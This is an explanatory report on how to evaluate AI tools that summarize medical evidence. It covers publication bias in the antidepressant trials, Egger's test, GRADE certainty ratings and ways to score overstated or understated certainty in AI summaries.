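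The highest attainable score is also easy to misread. When Jung and colleagues submitted the published conclusions of 100 of the reviews as if a tool had written them, they scored 0.95, so splitting texts into facts and judging them lowers the score only slightly. Because this test compared the reviewers' text with itself, it doesn't show that human experts would score 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent human result, because repeating a Cochrane review takes so long.

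A second team would probably score well below 0.95. It might emphasize different outcomes, mention harms that the first team reported only in the body of the review, or pool the results by another method. It might also include different studies, as otto-SR did when it reran 12 Cochrane reviews.

An evaluator could get a human score more cheaply from existing reviews than by commissioning new ones. Different groups often publish reviews of the same question, so one group's conclusions could be scored against another's with the same judge and formula. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 would look respectable if independent experts scored 0.5 on this test, but poor if they scored 0.8.

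## Testing for inherited publication bias

Two review teams can reach the same wrong conclusion because neither saw the trials that were never published in a journal. An AI summarizer that reads the same journals will make the same mistake, and scoring it against either review will count the mistake as correct. To detect the mistake, an evaluator needs a body of evidence for which someone has recovered the unpublished trials.

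### How a literature becomes too favorable

Even when a disappointing study is published, its authors may report only the outcomes that turned out well. Suppose a treatment does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard of statistical significance, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a benefit by luck (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the authors present that outcome as the main result, the paper will mislead readers even if every number in it is correct.

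The problem extends beyond medicine. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, a format in which the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but that preference would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

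### The antidepressant trials

Usually nobody can measure how much evidence is missing from the published literature. Antidepressants are an exception because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to register every trial they intend to use in seeking approval, set the methods in advance, and submit the results whatever they are. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

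| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but the journals presented 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) as positive. The FDA had judged 11 of those 48 questionable or negative. In all 11, the prespecified main outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

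Turner and colleagues also calculated the average benefit over placebo, in units of standard deviation. It was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data for all 74 trials, so the journals inflated it by about a third. The FDA's data for the published trials alone gave 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from leaving trials out and 0.04 from reporting the published ones selectively. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* uses the same three-way comparison to study rankings of the drugs.

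Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its FDA trials, so these findings don't mean that the drugs don't work. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They may also have overcounted the missing trials, because they ignored articles that covered several trials. In *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) investigate whether such articles are themselves a form of reporting bias.

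The bias has since shrunk. A 2022 update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues covered 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The estimated benefit was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. The share of negative trials whose publication agreed with the FDA rose from 11% to 47%, but more than half still had no publication that agreed.

A tool that reads only abstracts gets an even worse sample. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* traces 105 antidepressant trials, about half of them positive by the FDA's judgment. Journals published 77 of the trials, including 10 negative ones that were reported as positive. Another five were reported as negative but had spin in the abstract. By these counts, 67 of the 77 published trials (87%) would look favorable to someone who read only the abstracts.

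### What reviewers do about it

Reviewers start by searching registries for trials that fit their question. They match each trial to its publications and ask the sponsors about any that have none. When a trial has both a protocol and an article, they check whether the article's main outcome is the one the protocol named. Matching trials to articles is slow because the link often isn't obvious. Turner and colleagues had to compare doses, sample sizes, trial lengths and investigators' names.

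Registries are also incomplete. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, warns that sponsors fail to post many required results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Reviewers therefore also look for signs of missing trials in the published results.

The best-known tool for this is the funnel plot. It shows each study as a dot, with the effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. Small studies scatter more, so the dots should form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one lower corner will be empty.

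Egger's regression puts a number on the lopsidedness. It divides each study's effect by its standard error and fits a straight line against one over the standard error:

$$\frac{Y_i}{SE_i}=a+b\times\frac{1}{SE_i}+\text{error}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the effect in study *i*. Multiplying the line through by $SE_i$ gives $Y_i=b+a\times SE_i$. The original slope $b$ is therefore the effect predicted for a perfectly precise study, and the original intercept $a$ measures how much the effect grows as studies get less precise. In a symmetrical funnel, $a$ is close to zero.

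Take four invented studies, with positive effects favoring the treatment.

| Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error | 1 ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 0.05 | 3.50 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.83 | 3.3 |

The unweighted mean of the effects is 0.34, and the inverse-variance weighted mean is 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.29. Egger's regression line has an intercept of 1.5 and a slope of 0.10, so it predicts an effect of 0.10 for a perfectly precise study. That is below the interval because the interval accounts for random error but not for missing studies.

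These four points lie exactly on the line, which real studies never do. The test is used to check whether the intercept is further from zero than the scatter would explain. Reviewers usually want about ten studies before they run it.

Even a clear result can have causes other than publication bias. Small trials may enroll sicker patients, treat them more intensively or have weaker methods. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a significant Egger's test for 12 studies (p = 0.018), but attributes it to the small number of studies and the large differences between them. One small study had an unusually large effect, probably because its messages were personalized.

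Selection models estimate or assume how likely each kind of result was to be published, then give more weight to the kinds that were less likely to be. If journals published every significant result but only half of the others, each published non-significant result would count twice.

### How well the corrections work

The FDA data make it possible to grade these methods. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, applied a regression correction and a selection model to the published trials alone. Averaging their estimates for the 12 drugs gives the following:

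| Data and method | Average benefit over placebo |
|---|---|
| Published trials, no correction | 0.42 |
| Published trials, regression correction | 0.16 |
| Published trials, selection model | 0.34 |
| All FDA trials | 0.31 |

The regression overcorrected badly, reducing the benefit of fluoxetine almost to zero. The selection model came much closer, but its result depended on Trinquart and colleagues' assumptions about how often trials get published (typically around 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the least).

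Trinquart and colleagues saw no sign of asymmetry in the funnel plots for any of the 12 drugs, although nearly a third of the trials were missing. This may be because the missing trials weren't especially small. A funnel plot can only show a gap if the missing studies differ in size from the rest, and in Turner and colleagues' data the median published trial had 153 patients and the median unpublished one had 146.

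*External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) used a later collection of antidepressant trials that includes unpublished ones. This time Egger's test on the published trials was strongly significant, but a standard correction based on the same kind of regression was again inaccurate. It cut the estimate from 0.31 to 0.03, while the full set of trials gave 0.25 or 0.29, depending on the pooling method.

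An AI summarizer could correctly run Egger's test on the published trials, find nothing, and report no evidence of publication bias even when trials are missing. An evaluator should give it credit for running the test but not for ruling out bias. Checking trial registries deserves more credit because it can identify specific missing trials.

### Three routes into an AI summary

Publication bias can enter a summary through the model's training text, the search, or the writing. The training text matters even for a tool that searches, because models fill gaps with what they learned in training. A tool can also add its own bias when searching or writing, if it misses or omits papers with disappointing results that a careful reviewer would have found and reported.

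*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper about AI systems that do research, estimates that such a system could amplify publication bias 2.18 times. It gets this figure by multiplying factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated evaluation. Chauhan says these factors are rough estimates, not measurements of any system. The larger weakness is that the model defines every factor as at least 1, so it can't show a tool reducing the bias. The 2.18 figure is therefore a hypothesis rather than a finding.

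#### Training text

Lee argues that models trained on a literature full of successes will overestimate how often experiments succeed. To test this, Lee proposes taking 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, giving models the information available when each trial began, and comparing their predicted chances of success with the actual results. In a second experiment, the models would also see related trials, either only successes, only failures or a mix of the two. Lee expects that seeing only successes would make the predictions worse. Lee ran neither experiment and states that the paper contains no empirical validation.

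*Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predates the proposal and is the closest study to its first experiment. It tested whether several models could predict which trials would succeed. GPT-3.5 predicted success for practically all of more than 2,000 trials and correctly predicted fewer than 1% of the failures. Llama 3 correctly predicted 9%. GPT-4o correctly predicted 15% or 21% (the paper's table and text differ), but was tested on only about 43 trials. HINT, a model built for this task, correctly predicted 47% of the failures but also missed many of the successes.

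This looks like what Lee predicts, but publication bias is only one possible cause. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models were too optimistic in general forecasts, and the other two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic. The subject of the forecast made almost no difference. A model that is optimistic about everything will be optimistic about drug trials even if it learned no bias from journals.

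Other tests don't show a consistent lean. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), some models leaned strongly toward answering "no" and others strongly toward "yes". GPT-4o leaned toward "no", the reverse of its behavior on Jin and colleagues' trials, so the lean seems to depend on the question as well as the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that leading models were too reluctant to believe that the evidence they were given supported a hypothesis. If models absorb a positive bias from the literature, it doesn't reliably show up in their judgments.

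Lee also suggests comparing a model's optimism across medical fields, which would separate the explanations better. Some fields have more publication bias than others, and a model that learned its optimism from journals should be most optimistic in the fields with the most bias, whereas general optimism wouldn't follow that pattern.

Part of this work may already be done. Koyun had Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models predict the difference between treatment and comparison groups from trial protocols, and released every prediction. Koyun measured the size of the errors and found the models overconfident. Claude Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time. Researchers could use the predictions to check whether the models tend to overestimate benefit. They would first have to label whether an increase in each outcome is good, as with recovery, or bad, as with death.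 They would also have to account for some of the results being in the models' training data.

#### Retrieval and the choice of papers

There is better evidence that models favor open-access and highly cited papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields without letting them search. Of the real references, 77% to 92% were open access, compared with about 50% to 55% of the literature. The median reference from each model had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in these fields.

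The citation figures partly reflect the prompts, which asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work. Anyone answering that request would name highly cited papers. But Naser's finding is consistent with large experiments by Algaba and colleagues, summarized in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), in which models writing reference lists strongly favored highly cited papers and prestigious journals.

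These studies tested what models recall from memory, and search engines also favor some papers over others. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) removed both influences by asking models to write using random sets of 30 real papers from a fixed collection of 120. Every model cited a few papers far more often than chance would explain and kept leaving out others, however often they appeared in its sets. Experts given the same sets showed no comparable pattern. So a tool may narrow the evidence even when its search finds every relevant paper.

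None of these studies recorded whether the neglected papers had null results. A link is plausible, because researchers tend to cite positive trials more than negative ones, so a tool that favors cited papers would also favor positive trials. Chauhan adds that authors often leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, where search tools look. But none of the studies measured whether favoring cited papers leads to more positive conclusions. An evaluator can test for this bias by calculating recall separately for trials with positive and null results.

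The list of eligible trials has to come from a registry. A tool that found every published antidepressant trial would have 100% recall when measured against the journals, but when measured against the FDA's list, it would have found 37 of the 38 positive trials (97%) and 14 of the other 36 (39%).

#### Writing

The last route is the easiest to test and has the least direct evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee showed that summaries often drop the details that limit a finding. Null results could be dropped in the same way, but they didn't test for that. Kharawala and colleagues came closer, finding that o3-mini's data extraction was less complete for non-significant findings. They tested extraction into a table, though, and a summary has much less room.

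To test the writing alone, an evaluator can give the tool equal numbers of positive and null trials, matched for size and quality, and count how many of each the summary mentions. The trials must be matched because a short summary can reasonably leave out small or badly run ones.

### A paired test

The most direct test gives the same tool the same question twice, once with the published trials and once with all the registered ones. Adding two more sets makes it possible to explain any difference. For the older antidepressants, they would look like this:

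| Set | Trials supplied | Source of the results | Benefit by meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 51 published trials | Journal articles | 0.41 |
| 2 | The same 51 | FDA | 0.37 |
| 3 | All 74 | FDA | 0.31 |
| 4 | 51 chosen at random from the 74 | FDA | About 0.31, on average |

The difference between sets 1 and 2 shows the effect of selective reporting, and the difference between sets 2 and 3 shows the effect of the missing trials. Set 4 is a control. If the tool's answer changes as much between sets 3 and 4 as between sets 3 and 2, it is reacting to the number of trials rather than their results.

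The evaluator should rewrite all the trials in one short format, because journal articles and FDA reviews differ greatly in appearance and length. The drugs need false names, because a model has probably read about this famous case. The evaluator should also run the tool several times on each set, because its answers will vary even on the same input.

For each run, the evaluator records the size of the reported benefit, the wording of the conclusion and any warning about missing evidence. The direction of the effect alone would not reveal publication bias, because the drugs beat placebo in every set.

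Suppose a tool reports a benefit of 0.41 from set 1 and 0.31 from set 3. Its answers match the evidence it was given, so any bias in the first came from the journals. If it reports 0.41 and then 0.39, it is underusing the null trials, which suggests a problem with how it writes summaries or a prior belief that the treatment works. If it reports 0.31 both times, it may have recognized the drugs despite the false names, and the evaluator should check by asking it to identify them.

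Statistical corrections did badly on the trials in set 1, so it would be unfair to expect the tool to get the right number from them, but it is fair to expect a warning. The prompt should include the source of each set, so that a warning makes sense for a set of journal articles but not for a complete registry. If a tool adds "publication bias may be present" to 90% of its answers on set 1 and 88% on set 3, it is using a stock phrase regardless of the source.

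A harder version of the test gives the summarizer the 51 articles and the FDA's list of 74 trials, but not the results of the 23 trials missing from the articles. A careful reviewer would compare the articles with the list and report that 23 trials with 3,449 patients are unaccounted for. A tool that does its own searching should also have to find the list, and evaluators can check its logs to see whether it searched a registry.

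The tests should also cover topics other than antidepressants. Chauhan describes a possible case from psychology, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early experiments supported it, but a large 2016 replication with methods fixed in advance found little effect. An evaluator could give a tool the early papers alone, then add the replication. This would test whether the tool gives proper weight to one large null result among many small positive ones, though it wouldn't show what the unpublished early experiments had found.

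As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a paired test like this on an AI summarizer. There is good evidence that the medical literature is biased and that models favor prominent papers, and weaker, conflicting evidence that models overpredict success. No one has yet measured whether AI summaries make treatments look better than a careful human reading of the same journals would.

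## Measuring overstated certainty

A summary can get the direction and size of an effect right and still mislead readers about how much to trust the result. Systematic reviewers weigh several reasons for doubt, including missing trials, to reach a single certainty rating. An evaluator can compare this rating with the certainty that an AI summary conveys.

### How GRADE rates evidence

The most widely used rating scheme is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organizations have adopted. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain that Cochrane's authors use it to rate the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low.

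Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from observational studies, which don't assign treatment at random, starts at low because people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't. Reviewers who assess observational studies with ROBINS-I, a tool that covers this kind of bias, may start them at high, but should then usually take off two levels for the bias, so the rating nearly always ends up the same. *Core GRADE 4*, part of a 2025 series on the essentials of GRADE, keeps the simpler rule of starting observational evidence at low.

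Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency, when results differ widely and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when the confidence interval is too wide or the studies are too small
- publication bias, when studies or results are probably missing

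Reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, but no rating can fall below very low. They can also raise a rating, usually only for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect. For example, if the treated patients started out sicker and still did better, the true benefit is probably larger than the study found.

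The certainty of evidence for one treatment can differ by outcome. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in deep veins is high certainty (risk ratio 0.10, interval 0.04 to 0.26). For clots in surface veins, it is moderate because the interval runs from 0.18 to 1.13, which doesn't rule out a small increase. For swelling, it is low because the trials used an unvalidated measure and didn't blind the people using it. An AI summary that reports "high-certainty evidence for compression stockings" wrongly applies the rating for deep-vein clots to all three outcomes.

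The rating also depends on the exact claim. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 52 fewer to 6 fewer). The interval doesn't lower the rating if the claim is that corticosteroids reduce deaths at all, or that they prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000, because even its low end is 6 fewer deaths. If the claim is that they prevent at least 10, the interval crosses that threshold and the rating drops a level.

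The same method gives a rating for the evidence on the invented supplement. If 20% of people on placebo fall within a year, the pooled risk ratio of 0.90 (0.76 to 1.06) means that 20 fewer people per 1,000 would fall, with an interval from 48 fewer to 12 more. If reviewers regard 10 per 1,000 as the smallest difference that matters, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues usually lower the rating by two levels in such cases, so the evidence is low certainty at best. The unexplained gap between trials A and B could make it very low, even without considering the bias in trial A or the unpublished trial C.

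### The wording for each level

Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, provide standard sentences that combine the size of an effect with its certainty. Applied to the supplement, they look like this:

| Certainty | Code | If the supplement lowers the risk | If it makes little or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | The supplement reduces falls | The supplement results in little to no difference in falls |
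| Moderate | 3 | The supplement probably (or likely) reduces falls | The supplement probably results in little to no difference in falls |
| Low | 2 | The supplement may reduce falls | The supplement may result in little to no difference in falls |
| Very low | 1 | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the supplement on falls | The same sentence |

The codes make the wording easy to score, though they aren't part of the guidance. Words such as "slightly" and "large" describe the size of an effect and don't change the code, so "may result in a large reduction" is still coded 2.

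A keyword search can't do this coding reliably. For very low certainty, Santesso and colleagues also allow "may reduce falls but the evidence is very uncertain", which a search for "may" would code as 2 instead of 1. They also allow "the evidence suggests" for low certainty, but many people use that phrase for findings they consider solid.

Readers may also misunderstand the standard sentences. Santesso and colleagues tested drafts in workshops and in a survey of 110 people, of whom 72% were methodologists and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. The survey asked whether each sentence was acceptable, not what respondents thought it meant. Some objected that "may" could be read as "may or may not". Half rejected "appears" for low-certainty evidence, and some said it sounded supernatural. Santesso and colleagues dropped "appears" but kept "suggests", which 57% had rejected.

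The wording can also influence the rating. Guyatt and colleagues tell reviewers who can't decide whether to lower the rating by one level or two to ask whether "likely" or "may" would give readers the right message. In their example, a lower dose of steroids for inflamed blood vessels led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. They think "may" is right, so they lower the rating by two levels. This is sensible, but it makes the reference level partly a judgment about language.

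### A signed score

To score certainty apart from direction, an evaluator first records whether the summary has the direction of the effect right. The evaluator then codes the certainty that its wording conveys and subtracts the reference level. The average over *n* findings is

$$\text{mean shift}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(o_i-r_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the level of certainty that the summary's wording conveys for finding *i*, and $r_i$ is the level in the reference review. A positive number means overstated certainty. The table shows three invented tools summarizing the same five findings.

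| | Reference | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Finding 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean shift | | +1.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Overstated | | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Understated | | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tool A overstates four of the five findings. Tool B writes "may" every time, so its wording carries no information about the evidence, yet its mean shift is much closer to zero than tool A's. Tool C gets only one finding right, but its mean shift is zero because its errors cancel out.

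Evaluators should report overstatement and understatement separately. If they counted only overstatement, a developer could improve the score by making the tool hedge every claim. Understatement also does harm, since a patient who reads that a well-proven treatment "may" help has less reason to take it.

The mean shift also depends on the mix of findings, because a tool cannot overstate high-certainty evidence or understate very low-certainty evidence on this scale. A tool that never hedges would have a mean shift of +1.6 on the five findings above, but 0 on a set of only high-certainty findings. Averaging also gives every step equal weight, although the step from "may" to "probably" may matter more to a reader than the step from "probably" to a plain "reduces". Publishing a table of reference levels against conveyed levels avoids both problems.

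The reference and the summary must also make the same claim. "Corticosteroids reduce deaths from pneumonia" and "corticosteroids probably reduce deaths by an important amount" can both be correct, but subtracting one certainty level from the other gives a shift of +1.

A summary can overstate certainty even when it reports that a treatment has no effect. In MedEvidence, Polzak and colleagues' test, models often answered "no difference" when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain. A flat statement that a treatment makes no difference would get a 4, so if the evidence were of very low certainty, the shift would be +3. NotebookLM's claim of "absolute consensus" in the weather test would also get a 4, whatever the literature supported.

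An evaluator can run this test by giving the tool either a review that includes GRADE ratings or only the trials. With the review, the tool only has to repeat the ratings, so any change is a failure of faithfulness. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* makes the first version easier to run by asking authors to state the certainty of the evidence wherever they report results, including in the abstract, and to explain why they lowered it. With only the trials, the tool has to rate the certainty itself, which is much harder.

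Asking about uncertainty in the prompt, as Jung and colleagues did, can change the wording of the answer, so an evaluator should also test a prompt that doesn't mention uncertainty.

### Confidence, hedging and the evidence

A model's stated confidence is its estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Testers check its calibration, such as whether about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The certainty of evidence, by contrast, depends on the studies. When a Cochrane review in the model's input rates the evidence for a treatment as very uncertain, the model can and should have 99% confidence that the evidence is very uncertain.

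Hedging words don't reliably show how certain a summary is. "The drug may cause nausea" can mean that the evidence is weak, or that excellent trials found nausea in one patient in ten. The evaluator has to work out which meaning applies before coding a "may". A chatbot may also hedge every medical statement as a matter of style.

Checking whether a summary keeps its source's hedges is a useful test of faithfulness, but it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives an LLM judge six questions about certainty, including whether the summary drops words such as "may" and whether it turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. Four of the six cover only overstatement, so a summary that added "may" to every sentence would probably still score well. Thelwall suggests the term "weak hallucination" for cases where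 a model states no false fact but misrepresents how strong the evidence is. A summary that keeps every hedge could still do this if the source's authors overstated their finding.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters to grade the strength of evidence for short clinical claims, using one of four grades. Their answers were no better than chance. But a simple statistical model trained on the language models' internal activations could partly predict the grade, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Most of that predictive power came from the wording of the claims, and it didn't apply to other topics or grading systems.

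This is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. They received only the claim, without any studies, and nobody can apply GRADE to a single sentence. About 96% of the graded claims came from individual trials, which the study graded by ranking the trials' risk-of-bias scores against each other. The "high" grade is a worse problem, because 396 of its 513 claims are false by the study's own labels. Nearly all of those 396 are false because they describe medical practices that a later trial overturned, yet they kept the grade they seemed to deserve before that trial. A model that answered "very low" because of the later trial would have been marked wrong.

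### AI-assigned GRADE ratings

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) covers the more realistic task of rating a whole review. The study tested URSE, which applies an algorithm based on an adapted version of GRADE, on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE's ratings matched those of human evaluators 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

URSE did better on the separate parts of the rating than on the overall rating. It was 97% accurate on the number of participants (which it used to judge imprecision), 90% on a measure of inconsistency, 98% on the review's AMSTAR score, and 73% on risk of bias. If any single mistake changed the final rating, and the mistakes were independent, overall accuracy would be the product of these four figures, about 62%. That this is close to the actual 63.2% may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how a rating can often be wrong even when most of its inputs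 are right.

The adaptation uses a review's AMSTAR score, which isn't one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating. It also uses the number of participants, which is only a rough guide to imprecision, since Guyatt and colleagues look first at whether the confidence interval crosses the threshold. Neither percentage agreement nor ordinary kappa shows whether a tool's wrong ratings were too high or too low, so a signed score should accompany them.

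Risk of bias was URSE's weakest part, and people find it difficult too. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, a July 2026 study, compared risk of bias judgments from ChatGPT-o3, a panel of assessors and published reviews. The median kappa was 0.33 between ChatGPT-o3 and the panel, 0.28 between the published reviews and the panel, and 0.14 between ChatGPT-o3 and the published reviews. ChatGPT-o3 agreed with the panel about as well as the human reviewers did, but neither agreed with it well. When people disagree this much about one of the inputs to GRADE, a one-level difference between an AI rating and a published rating isn't necessarily an AI error.

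*GUIDE* (October 2026) describes a system for producing clinical guidelines in which two AI agents rate the evidence in parallel and an expert is called in if they disagree. This won't catch a mistake that both agents make. The agents assess risk of bias, indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency, but the paper's list leaves out publication bias, and omitting a reason to lower ratings can only raise them. The GRADE Working Group requires explicit consideration of every domain before anyone describes an assessment as GRADE.

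The Working Group is developing its own tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that follows decision rules drawn from official guidance and supports human raters rather than replacing them. The group is still evaluating the rules and the interface, and plans to add generative AI later. Using fixed rules for the final step seems wise, because Claude's risk-of-bias ratings improved when Huang and colleagues applied RoB 2's algorithm to its answers.

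Some choices can't be reduced to rules, however. In a piece for the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, developers of Core GRADE write that their work on an AI tool has shown that people and AI need to collaborate intensely. Reviewers must specify or check the original question, the source for the baseline risk, and the threshold that defines an important effect. In the pneumonia example, changing that threshold from 5 deaths to 10 lowers the rating by a level. An evaluator should therefore give the AI tool the same threshold the human reviewers used.

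### Underconfident models in biology

Most evidence so far, including the MedEvidence and SciConBench results on uncertain effects, suggests overconfidence. EDB-Bio, an October 2026 benchmark, seems to show the opposite.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* introduces EDB-Bio, which contains 96,000 hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cell. The researchers give the model up to 16 results from related experiments and prompt it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. They compare this probability with the result of the experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, which the model is not shown.

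The Brier score measures the errors as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Half of the hypotheses are true, so the best constant answer is 50%, which scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did not do significantly better than that. Their probabilities were still informative. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would give the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%.

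The models' main problem was what the researchers call underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too low, not that they hedged too much. If a model gives each hypothesis in a group a 10% chance and 40% of them turn out to be true, the model is underconfident in this sense, but a summary that called those hypotheses "very unlikely" would overstate the case against them.

The models also changed their probability estimates too much after single results. To measure this, the researchers compared the change in log-odds implied by each model's estimates with the actual change in the log-odds that the hypothesis was true. A slope of 1 means that the model's updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they were too large. For example, suppose a model raises its estimate from 20% to 50% after one supportive result, which multiplies the odds by 4. With a slope of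 0.5, the result justified only doubling the odds, which would raise the estimate to about 33%.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Alibaba's Qwen3 answering without reasoning first, and the two leading models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89. So a model can start out too skeptical and still give too much weight to the next experiment. The two errors can partly cancel out, which is another reason not to rely on an average.

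Models also misjudged which experiments were relevant. In the genetics questions, all of them gave too much weight to indirect evidence about the same variant. In the drug questions, Claude Opus 5 favored broad summaries over measurements closer to the hypothesis. Both kinds of evidence would count as indirect under GRADE. Some models also gave extra weight to whichever result came first. An evaluator can test an AI summarizer for this by shuffling the trials and checking whether "may" turns into "probably".

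### Why the results differ

One likely explanation is that the researchers selected hypotheses so that exactly half were true. In ordinary research, a low starting probability would be reasonable because most drugs probably don't affect most genes. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly, so either this isn't the whole explanation or the models didn't follow the instruction well.

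EDB-Bio also gives models short, structured results without any authors' conclusions, while a medical abstract often includes a conclusion, sometimes with spin, that the model can repeat. Models answer EDB-Bio with a number, and a model that gives a treatment a 60% chance of working might still write "the treatment works" in a summary. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are also newer than the models in MedEvidence, so they may be more skeptical. But both tests included Qwen3 models, and Qwen3 was underconfident in EDB-Bio too, so the newer models probably don't explain the whole difference.

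The overreaction fits the medical findings better. A model that reads too much into one experiment might also read too much into one promising trial. These studies used different models, subjects and questions, so we can't tell from them how much each difference matters. A direct test would give one model a set of trials and ask for both a probability and a one-sentence conclusion. If the conclusion expressed more certainty than the probability, the fault would lie in the model's writing.

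### Prompts and training

Prompts have worked poorly so far. The instruction to start from 50% made the models in EDB-Bio worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. In MedEvidence, telling models to grade the evidence first didn't consistently help. Giving an AI summarizer the table of GRADE sentences would probably make it use the right vocabulary, but it would still have to choose the right row.

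Rescaling works better in EDB-Bio, where the researchers adjusted each model's probabilities with a curve fitted to hypotheses whose answers they knew. The adjustment brought each model's calibration close to that of a model trained for the task, but it couldn't improve the model's ranking of the hypotheses, and it requires hypotheses with known answers.

Training improved both. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. Two learned to minimize the Brier score, and the third to minimize cross-entropy, another penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Both penalties are lowest on average when the stated probability matches how often the hypothesis is true. For example, if a certain kind of hypothesis is true 70% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for answering 70%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.30 for 100%. The cross-entropy version had the best Brier score, 0.177,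 but its slope was only 0.41, compared with 0.89 for one of the other versions. Good overall forecasts therefore don't guarantee a sensible reaction to each new result.

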